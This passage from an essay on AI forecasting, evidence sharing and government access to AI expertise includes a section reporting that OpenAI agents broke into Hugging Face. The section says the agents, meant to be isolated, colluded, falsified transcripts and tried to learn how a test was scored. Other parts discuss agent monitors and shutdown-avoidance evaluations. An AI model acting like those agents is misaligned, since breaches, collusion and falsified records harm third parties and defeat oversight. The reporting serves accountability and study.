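| Anthropic | Roughly 4 months | METR's measurements | 8-fold |
| AISI | 4.7 months | AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, since late 2024 | 6-fold |

Any weakness in METR's data affects everyone who uses them. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its choice of tasks also matters. The doubling time for horizons since 2024 was 109 days with its older set of tasks and 89 with the newer one, although the group of models tested also differed slightly. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its measurements. Until then, anyone who relied on the published horizons had the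 same mistake, so comparing their conclusions would not have exposed it.

AISI adds the most new evidence. It derived its 4.2-month doubling time from METR's figures, and the estimate falls to 4 months with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model included. But AISI also has its own cybersecurity tasks, and it timed human experts on more than a third of them. In February 2026, these tasks gave a doubling time of 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models did much better than the trend predicted.

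The second set of measurements corroborates the first but is not fully independent of it. Both organisations test many of the same models on self-contained tasks, and METR's set includes some cybersecurity. METR also now runs its tests on software that AISI developed, although its checks suggest that this had little effect on the results. If AI companies have become especially good at training models for self-contained tasks, both trends will overstate progress on messier work. The agreement is also recent, as AISI's estimate in November 2025 was a doubling time of 8 months.

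The AI Futures Project took no measurements of its own. Its two forecasters shortened their earlier estimate of the current doubling time, which was 5.5 months, partly because METR's new series was faster and partly because newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. The project adds its judgement about what the trend means and other evidence, such as the rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding tool and the views of some AI company researchers. By August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it had also added methods based on revenue and on the extra productivity that AI gives developers. Its overall forecast therefore has more support than its estimate of the doubling time.

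Anthropic presents the four-month figure as evidence from outside the company and credits METR in a footnote. It refers to tasks that models can "reliably" complete, but its examples are 50% horizons, the task lengths at which a model fails half the time. Anthropic adds data on its own work. For instance, the average speed-up its models achieved on some code for training a small AI system rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This evidence does not depend on METR, but it comes from a company with a stake in the answer, and it doesn't measure a doubling time.

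METR and the AI Futures Project have drawn on each other's work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's timelines model, and gives its result as 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The original model used METR's time horizons, so the two forecasts share much of their basis, and any agreement between them does little to confirm either.

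News reports make these links harder to see. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes the 4.2-month figure to METR, but AISI calculated it. *Anthropic: Claude Authors 80%+ of Code, Task Length Doubling Every 4 Months*, on the site gentic news, wrongly credits the four-month figure to Anthropic's "internal metrics". A reader of all these accounts could easily count five sources, but there are only two sets of measurements. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the two sets would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

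### The biological anchors report

An earlier forecast shows how one person's assumption can spread. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She shared the result with LessWrong readers in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and warned that it might well contain errors. The report became known as Bio Anchors, short for "biological anchors".

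Cotra's report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then when developers could afford that much. Nobody knew how much was needed, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in all of animal evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she divided 90% of the probability among the resulting estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected how quickly spending would grow, computing prices would fall, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median forecast was the early 2050s.

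The draft was very influential. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's review of it, predicted that it would affect millions of dollars of funding. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, called it the best available method for making a best guess. Many of Clarke's respondents deferred to Cotra, and other forecasters built on her model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

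A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the report's assumptions held up well, and that its estimate of progress in algorithms caused most of its error. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a single paper, which used six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and assumed about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at a factor of three a year.

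In Cotra's and Davidson's models, effective computation, which allows for better algorithms, grew 3.6-fold a year. On Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold a year, so the error compounds to a factor of about 230 after five years. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. Anyone who adopted the original date was therefore relying, probably without knowing it, on a cautious adjustment to a study of six image-recognition models. The correction has a similar weakness because it depends heavily on one organisation's estimates.

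The review calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but it is too early to say that the date was wrong. The report defined transformative AI as AI that could speed up economic growth roughly tenfold, a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

Cotra soon changed her mind. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported her new median of 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Someone who still quoted her 2020 date after that was deferring to a view she no longer held. Readers also challenged the estimate of progress in algorithms. In the comments on her update, one said the estimate seemed to have only one source, and another had heard that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

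Forecasters can use someone else's model and reach a different conclusion. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model and reportedly based *AI 2027* on it, but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation needed. His dates were much earlier than hers. The two forecasts would share any error in the model's structure, but not errors in the figures he replaced.

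Cotra now works at METR and uses its data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that in January she had forecast that the longest 50% horizon for software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Her judgement is still useful, but people should not count her forecast and METR's data as separate evidence for fast progress.

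### Reporting beliefs without double counting

Clarke suspected that everything people in his community believed about AI timelines came from perhaps ten people. If so, people who kept hearing the same views would become overconfident, and groups of friends would settle on similar dates for no good reason. He suggested that people say whom they defer to whenever they give a date, and ask others how they arrived at theirs. In one of his sample answers, someone thinks for half an hour, puts her own numbers into Cotra's model and gets a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts all of the model's assumptions. A listener can tell from this answer which parts are Cotra's, but couldn't from "2030" alone.

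The main obstacle to naming sources is the effort it takes. Many people don't remember where they got a belief, and the reader who traced the claim to Hassabis complained that people often don't reply when asked. Admitting to deference can also be embarrassing among people who admire independent thought. Naming only the nearest source may not be enough. A person who truthfully says she relies on Anthropic for the four-month figure will leave out METR unless she has read the footnote that cites it.

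People can also give their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered view. Suppose four colleagues initially put the probability of an event at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, then talk it over and all move to the average of 30%. A newcomer who hears "30%" four times will think the question is nearly settled, unless she also hears the original figures and sees how uncertain it is. But someone who gives only her independent impression may mislead a listener who wants her best guess, and it can be hard to keep the impression separate from the overall view.

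Groups can avoid some of the problem by collecting forecasts in writing before anyone speaks. In the example with Ann and Ben, this would prevent a cascade because each person's answer would be based only on their own signal. It can't remove errors that people already had, such as those from a paper they had all read. Another drawback is that individuals tend to discount other people's views once they have settled on a number. To get around this, a group can keep the first answers and average them, then use the discussion to look for mistakes and missing evidence.

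Another remedy, based on the effective-number formula, is to look for sources whose errors are likely to differ. One of Clarke's commenters complained that people in AI safety neglect whole fields, such as the history of technology and mainstream cognitive science, and sometimes treat a sceptic's opinion as a reason to believe the opposite. Experts in these fields may know less about current AI systems, but they are less likely to share the AI safety community's mistakes. However, a listener may mistake an outsider's ignorance for independence, and an outsider who is wrong by 60 years adds very little to a forecaster who is typically wrong by 20.

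All these practices assume that people know when they are deferring, which another commenter on Clarke's post doubted. The commenter argued that people who hear technical reasons for a forecast date may think they are responding to the reasons when they are deferring to the person who gave them. That person chose which arguments to pass on, and might not have mentioned a counterargument even if they knew one. The commenter concluded that such evidence is nearly always a form of testimony. Clarke thought that someone who finds an argument convincing and adopts it is not deferring, and that independent impressions can properly include other people's arguments.

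"Nearly always" seems too strong, because a person who checks a calculation can find an error in it, whoever showed it to her. But the commenter is right that checking each argument does not correct for how somebody selected them. Suppose a woman's friend thinks AGI is near and gives her five arguments that she finds sound. If there are equally sound arguments on the other side that he would never have shown her, she would have received the same five whether AGI was near or not. By Goldman's test, they should hardly change her view. She can ask him for the best argument against his position or read someone who disagrees with him, though both take time. If she does neither, she should say that she finds her friend's arguments convincing but hasn't looked for others.

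## How governments get expertise about AI that they do not have

AI companies choose much of the evidence that reaches officials who take advice on AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

### From a company's tests to a minister

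Suppose a minister must decide whether to restrict a new model that might help people make weapons. The first evidence comes from the developer, which tests the model and publishes some of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. An outside evaluator may run further tests on terms agreed with the developer. A scientific panel then summarises the published research, and an adviser shortens the summary to a page or two.

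| Step | Who chooses what to measure | What may be missing | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal tests | The developer | Nothing, for the few people who see them | The developer's staff and any outsiders it lets in |
| System card | The developer | Results it considers secret, dangerous or unimportant | Outsiders, for tests they can repeat on the released model |
| Outside evaluator's report | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Whatever the developer may redact | Other people with the same access |
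| Scientific panel's summary | The panel, mostly from published research | Evidence that nobody published | Anyone who reads the cited studies |
| Advice to the minister | The adviser | Caveats and minority views | The minister, if she asks for the sources |

The later documents are easier to check, but checking them reveals less. A reader can check whether a panel described a system card correctly, but not whether the developer left a worrying test out of the card.

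### How much AI research AI does

Governments have a strong interest in knowing whether AI is speeding up AI research, since faster progress would leave them less time to make rules. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show whether this is happening and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. The published data series on the subject come from those companies.

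In September 2026, Anthropic released a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

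Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because they don't have the records. They also can't tell how much of the rise since February came from changes in the work rather than changes in how staff wrote about it.

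The index measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

Some details changed in the press. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. According to Mint, that 90% includes the work Claude leads, so Claude collaborates without leading on about 64%. An official who added Ghaffary's 90% to the 25% in the title would get more than 100%.

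Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of their bad behaviour. Somebody would have to examine a sample of the decisions the monitor let through to find out which.

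In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's pace of improvement at about double its earlier rate. METR's main quantitative evidence was that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR drew its own conclusions but relied on Anthropic's measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the scores came from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and included models that the company had not released.

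METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though Infobae reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

Officials who read Anthropic's own documents would have seen lower figures. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, because it left out the newest unreleased models. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 called the speed-up significant but put it at less than double. METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high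 than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

The public sentence was therefore accurate by Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

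Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions in METR's assessment made it harder for others to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a weaker one for withholding it from a government body that can keep secrets.

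### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then said the agents were its own and that it had been testing their cybersecurity skills. Officials who wanted to know whose agents they were had to wait for OpenAI to identify them.

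In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, jointly published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The joint report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

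OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The reviewers tested the new set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a meaningful check on the transcripts, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

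The reviewers also relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps had occurred in a ten-day period for which the reviewers had almost no records. They took its word that the main model was a research model not intended for release. The transcripts themselves were open to doubt because the agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them. The falsifications the reviewers found were all obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

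The transcripts were so long that the reviewers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Human readers would have been more reliable but could not have read everything in the time available.

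OpenAI's agreement with the reviewers limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. They could not investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. These are probably the questions a regulator would most want someone independent to answer.

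OpenAI addressed some of them in its own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. OpenAI said it had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The warning signs were presumably real, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but OpenAI had an obvious motive to leave some out.

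The outside investigation corrected at least one part of the public account. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test. METR and Redwood read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An official who relied only on the July coverage would have misunderstood the agents' aim.

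The two August reports are not independent evidence, because OpenAI based its report partly on the outside investigation, and the outside investigators worked from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's records are a better check because OpenAI did not produce them, but they cover only what happened on Hugging Face's side.

METR has since argued for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these would also cover which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts first. Some critics of the August arrangement want a law to require such access after serious incidents, as happens with air accidents, so that the company involved doesn't set the terms.

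### Scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to summarise the research for governments. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to its second full edition, which came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, as do reviewers from companies and civil society. But Bengio and the writers decide what the report says, and they do not recommend particular policies.

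The writers describe disagreement in words, without a vote or an average. For instance, they say that experts' views vary widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and they describe the considerations on each side. This avoids suggesting a false consensus and gives officials some of the reasons. But a minister may want to know how many experts hold a view, and "some experts" could mean three people or three hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys provide numbers but much less of the reasoning, so it makes sense to read both.

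The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's main task is to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first report is due for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States.

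The EU has a panel of independent experts that helps enforce its AI Act. The Commission can appoint up to 60 members, who must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models and must publicly declare their interests. They advise the Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert is the panel's most important output because it can lead the Commission to investigate the model.

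The UN requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies, so it can appoint someone who has built the newest systems. The EU's rules protect more strictly against conflicts of interest, but its panel loses those people's knowledge. Under either set of rules, a panel writing about the speed of research at Anthropic could cite METR's conclusion but could not examine most of the evidence for it, which is redacted.

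### Getting evidence more directly

Some governments employ their own testers. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release. A government with its own testers can decide what to test and doesn't have to rely on a developer's system card for the results. But early access has depended mainly on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked the tests could stop cooperating.

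Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can compel a developer to provide documents and information, and the expert panel can ask it to do so when the panel needs them for its work. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

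These powers are formally strong, but the Commission has to know what to ask for. If it didn't know that a risk report had a private version, it might request only the public one. The Act also largely exempts research and development on models that a company has not put on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model, and much of the evidence for Anthropic's speed-up came from unreleased models, so the Commission's powers may be weakest for the most important systems.

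Illinois has turned to audits of AI developers in Senate Bill 315. An auditor can establish whether a company kept its commitments, which outsiders usually can't. But the value of an audit depends on the standard the company is held to. If an auditor confirms that a company followed a safety policy it wrote itself, the public still doesn't know whether the policy was any good.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for "verifying" and "auditing" to mean much. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In her view, safety standards will not develop if everyone must rely on evaluators' private judgment, so more of the evidence must be public. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face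 investigation, so she is criticising an arrangement that gives her own employer influence.

In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to embedding independent evaluators, and it joined other companies in a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would be the first to get access like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

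Anthropic plans three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risk. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. These terms look better than those for the study of research speed, which began earlier and, McCandlish says, was separate. Nobody can properly judge the terms for METR's risk findings until METR publishes one that Anthropic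 would prefer not to make public.

### Capture and knowledge

Regulatory capture, in which the people who are supposed to oversee an industry come to serve its interests, can happen without bribery. CNA describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and notes experts' concern that the companies choose their reviewers. A reviewer who is too critical might not be invited back, and one who has never been inside a company is less useful to governments.

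METR was unusually open about this pressure. In the Hugging Face report, its team wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their main conclusions. METR takes no payment from companies for this work, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies do provide access and free use of their models. The reviewers used about $400,000 worth of free model credits in six days at OpenAI. Few non-profits could easily pay that much, so a reviewer that refuses payment can still depend on a company for free credits.

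The main argument against keeping AI developers at a distance is that they know the most about the systems they build, and governments would be badly informed without them. The speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic supports this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People at AI companies had been warning of faster progress for some time. Outsiders who saw only the released models could reasonably have thought that little had changed.

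People who have the best information can still draw poor conclusions from it. Anthropic's staff, for instance, estimated that AI sped up their own work far more than METR estimated it sped up the company as a whole. A person can write code much faster without the company finishing its next model much sooner, so anyone who used the staff's answers to measure the company's progress would have been badly misled. Governments need developers' data and their explanations of it, but they don't have to accept developers' judgments about what the data imply or how much risk is acceptable.

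METR's review of the August risk report suggests that this separation can work. Anthropic supplied the private figures, and METR used them to question how the company had described its speed-up. A captured reviewer would probably have accepted the public wording. But this is a single case, and Anthropic volunteered for review, so it is weak evidence about companies that refuse to admit outside reviewers.

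By Goldman's test, an official who can't see the evidence can treat heavy redaction as a sign that a company is hiding something alarming only if the company would have redacted less had the truth been reassuring. Anthropic would have wanted to keep its research methods from competitors in either case, so the official can learn very little from the redactions alone. She can learn more from whether the evaluator's conclusions depend on the missing evidence, which METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to say. METR's conclusions in the study of research speed did depend on such evidence, and METR added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of it.

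## How to decide when the experts disagree

People who can see all the evidence about AI can still disagree about what it means, so officials often have to act before the experts agree. Two well-informed groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century differed by a factor of more than 150.

### Two groups that could not persuade each other

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week study in April and May 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people the researchers called "concerned". The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the researchers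 expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of this group.

Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

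Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

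Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups still disagreed. In a final survey, each group listed much the same arguments for the other side as that side gave for itself. This is a fairly weak test of understanding, though, and some participants complained that the other group had misread them. Small changes of mind are also common when researchers work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

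### Which evidence would change their minds

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. For each event, the table gives each group's median forecast of the chance that it will happen by 2030 and of the risk of catastrophe if it does. The medians often come from different people, so together they don't represent one person's beliefs.

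| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
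| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

The question about evaluators would bring the groups closest together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to only 1%. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect to change her mind much. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

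Each group would learn most from its own peers. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably expected their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information, and were not just planning to conform. If so, each group would be deferring to its own peers' judgment.

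Much of the dispute is about speed. Both groups thought AI had roughly a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

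The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Forecasting records don't settle which approach is better, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

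A listener who trusts both groups equally might average their estimates, but the result depends heavily on how she does it. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is 10.06%. The main alternative uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds are 0.25 for the concerned group and about 0.0012 for the sceptics. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product:

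√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Converting this back to a probability gives 0.0173 / 1.0173, or 1.7%.

The choice of method can decide whether to act. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, the precaution is worth taking on average when

p > C / L

If the precaution costs 5% of the loss and would prevent all of it, the listener should take it when the probability of the loss is 10% and refuse it when the probability is 1.7%. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%, and even the plain average barely justifies it.

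The two methods lead to opposite decisions only when the threshold lies between 1.7% and 10%. If a precaution has small enough downsides to put its threshold below 0.12%, the listener doesn't need to average, because even the sceptics' figure justifies it. Many of the sceptics thought their own low figures were worryingly high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one says that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance.

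The main argument for the plain average is that it gives the right expected loss if one group is right and the listener has no idea which. She then faces an even chance of a 20% risk or a 0.12% risk, for an overall risk of 10.06%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this method and considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%.

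The plain average also stops one very confident person from overruling everyone else. The lowest forecast at the start of the 2023 study was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could know enough about the rest of the century to justify that. Combining that forecast with one of 20% gives about 0.0016% using the geometric mean of the odds, but 10% using the plain average.

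The case for the geometric mean of the odds is that a very low probability can contain information that a plain average loses. An expert who says 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 ought to have strong evidence for the difference. If a second expert says 10%, the plain average is about 5% either way, but the geometric mean falls from about 1% to 0.3%.

The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a discovery doubles both groups' odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of the odds gives a listener the same answer whether she averages before or after the doubling. With the plain average, she gets 16.8% if the groups update first, and 18.3% if she averages first and then doubles the odds. On geopolitical questions with known outcomes, the geometric mean of the odds has also tended to be more accurate than the plain average. But few of those questions had probabilities near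 0.1%, and checking forecasts that low would take thousands of questions.

For these two groups, the plain average seems the better guide. They had heard each other's evidence and still disagreed about how fast the world can change, so their forecasts are more like rival theories than separate pieces of evidence. But giving the groups equal weight is also a choice, and a reader who trusts the sceptics twice as much would get a plain average of 6.7%. The median of all 22 final forecasts is only about 2.2%, because it falls between the highest sceptic's forecast of 2% and the lowest concerned participant's forecast of 2.4%. Recruiting more people from one side would have moved the median towards that side.

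### Reasons not to average

No formula can combine two probabilities correctly in every case, because the numbers leave out what each expert knows. Suppose a machine has a fault in one of three parts, each equally likely. One engineer tests only part A, finds it sound and puts the chance that part C is faulty at 50%. Another tests only part B, finds it sound and also says 50%. Any average of their figures is 50%, but someone who asks what they tested will know that the fault is in part C.

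Averaging probabilities can also mislead when the quantity that matters is not proportional to the probability. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance that AI eliminates a translator's job at 20%, and another puts it at 1%. If the chance stays the same every year, the job will last an average of 5 years according to the first adviser and 100 according to the second. Averaging the two chances gives 10.5% a year, which implies that the job will last about 9.5 years. But if each adviser is equally likely to be right, the job will last an average of 52.5 years. The translator would learn more from both forecasts than from either average.

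A decision-maker can instead estimate how each option would turn out under each forecast, and choose one that does fairly well under all of them. For example, a rule that AI companies must report serious accidents would be useful if the concerned group is right, and would still help with ordinary fraud and hacking if the sceptics are. This approach is often called robust choice. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which forecasts to consider, and including a very unlikely one can lead to an expensive plan that almost nobody thinks necessary.

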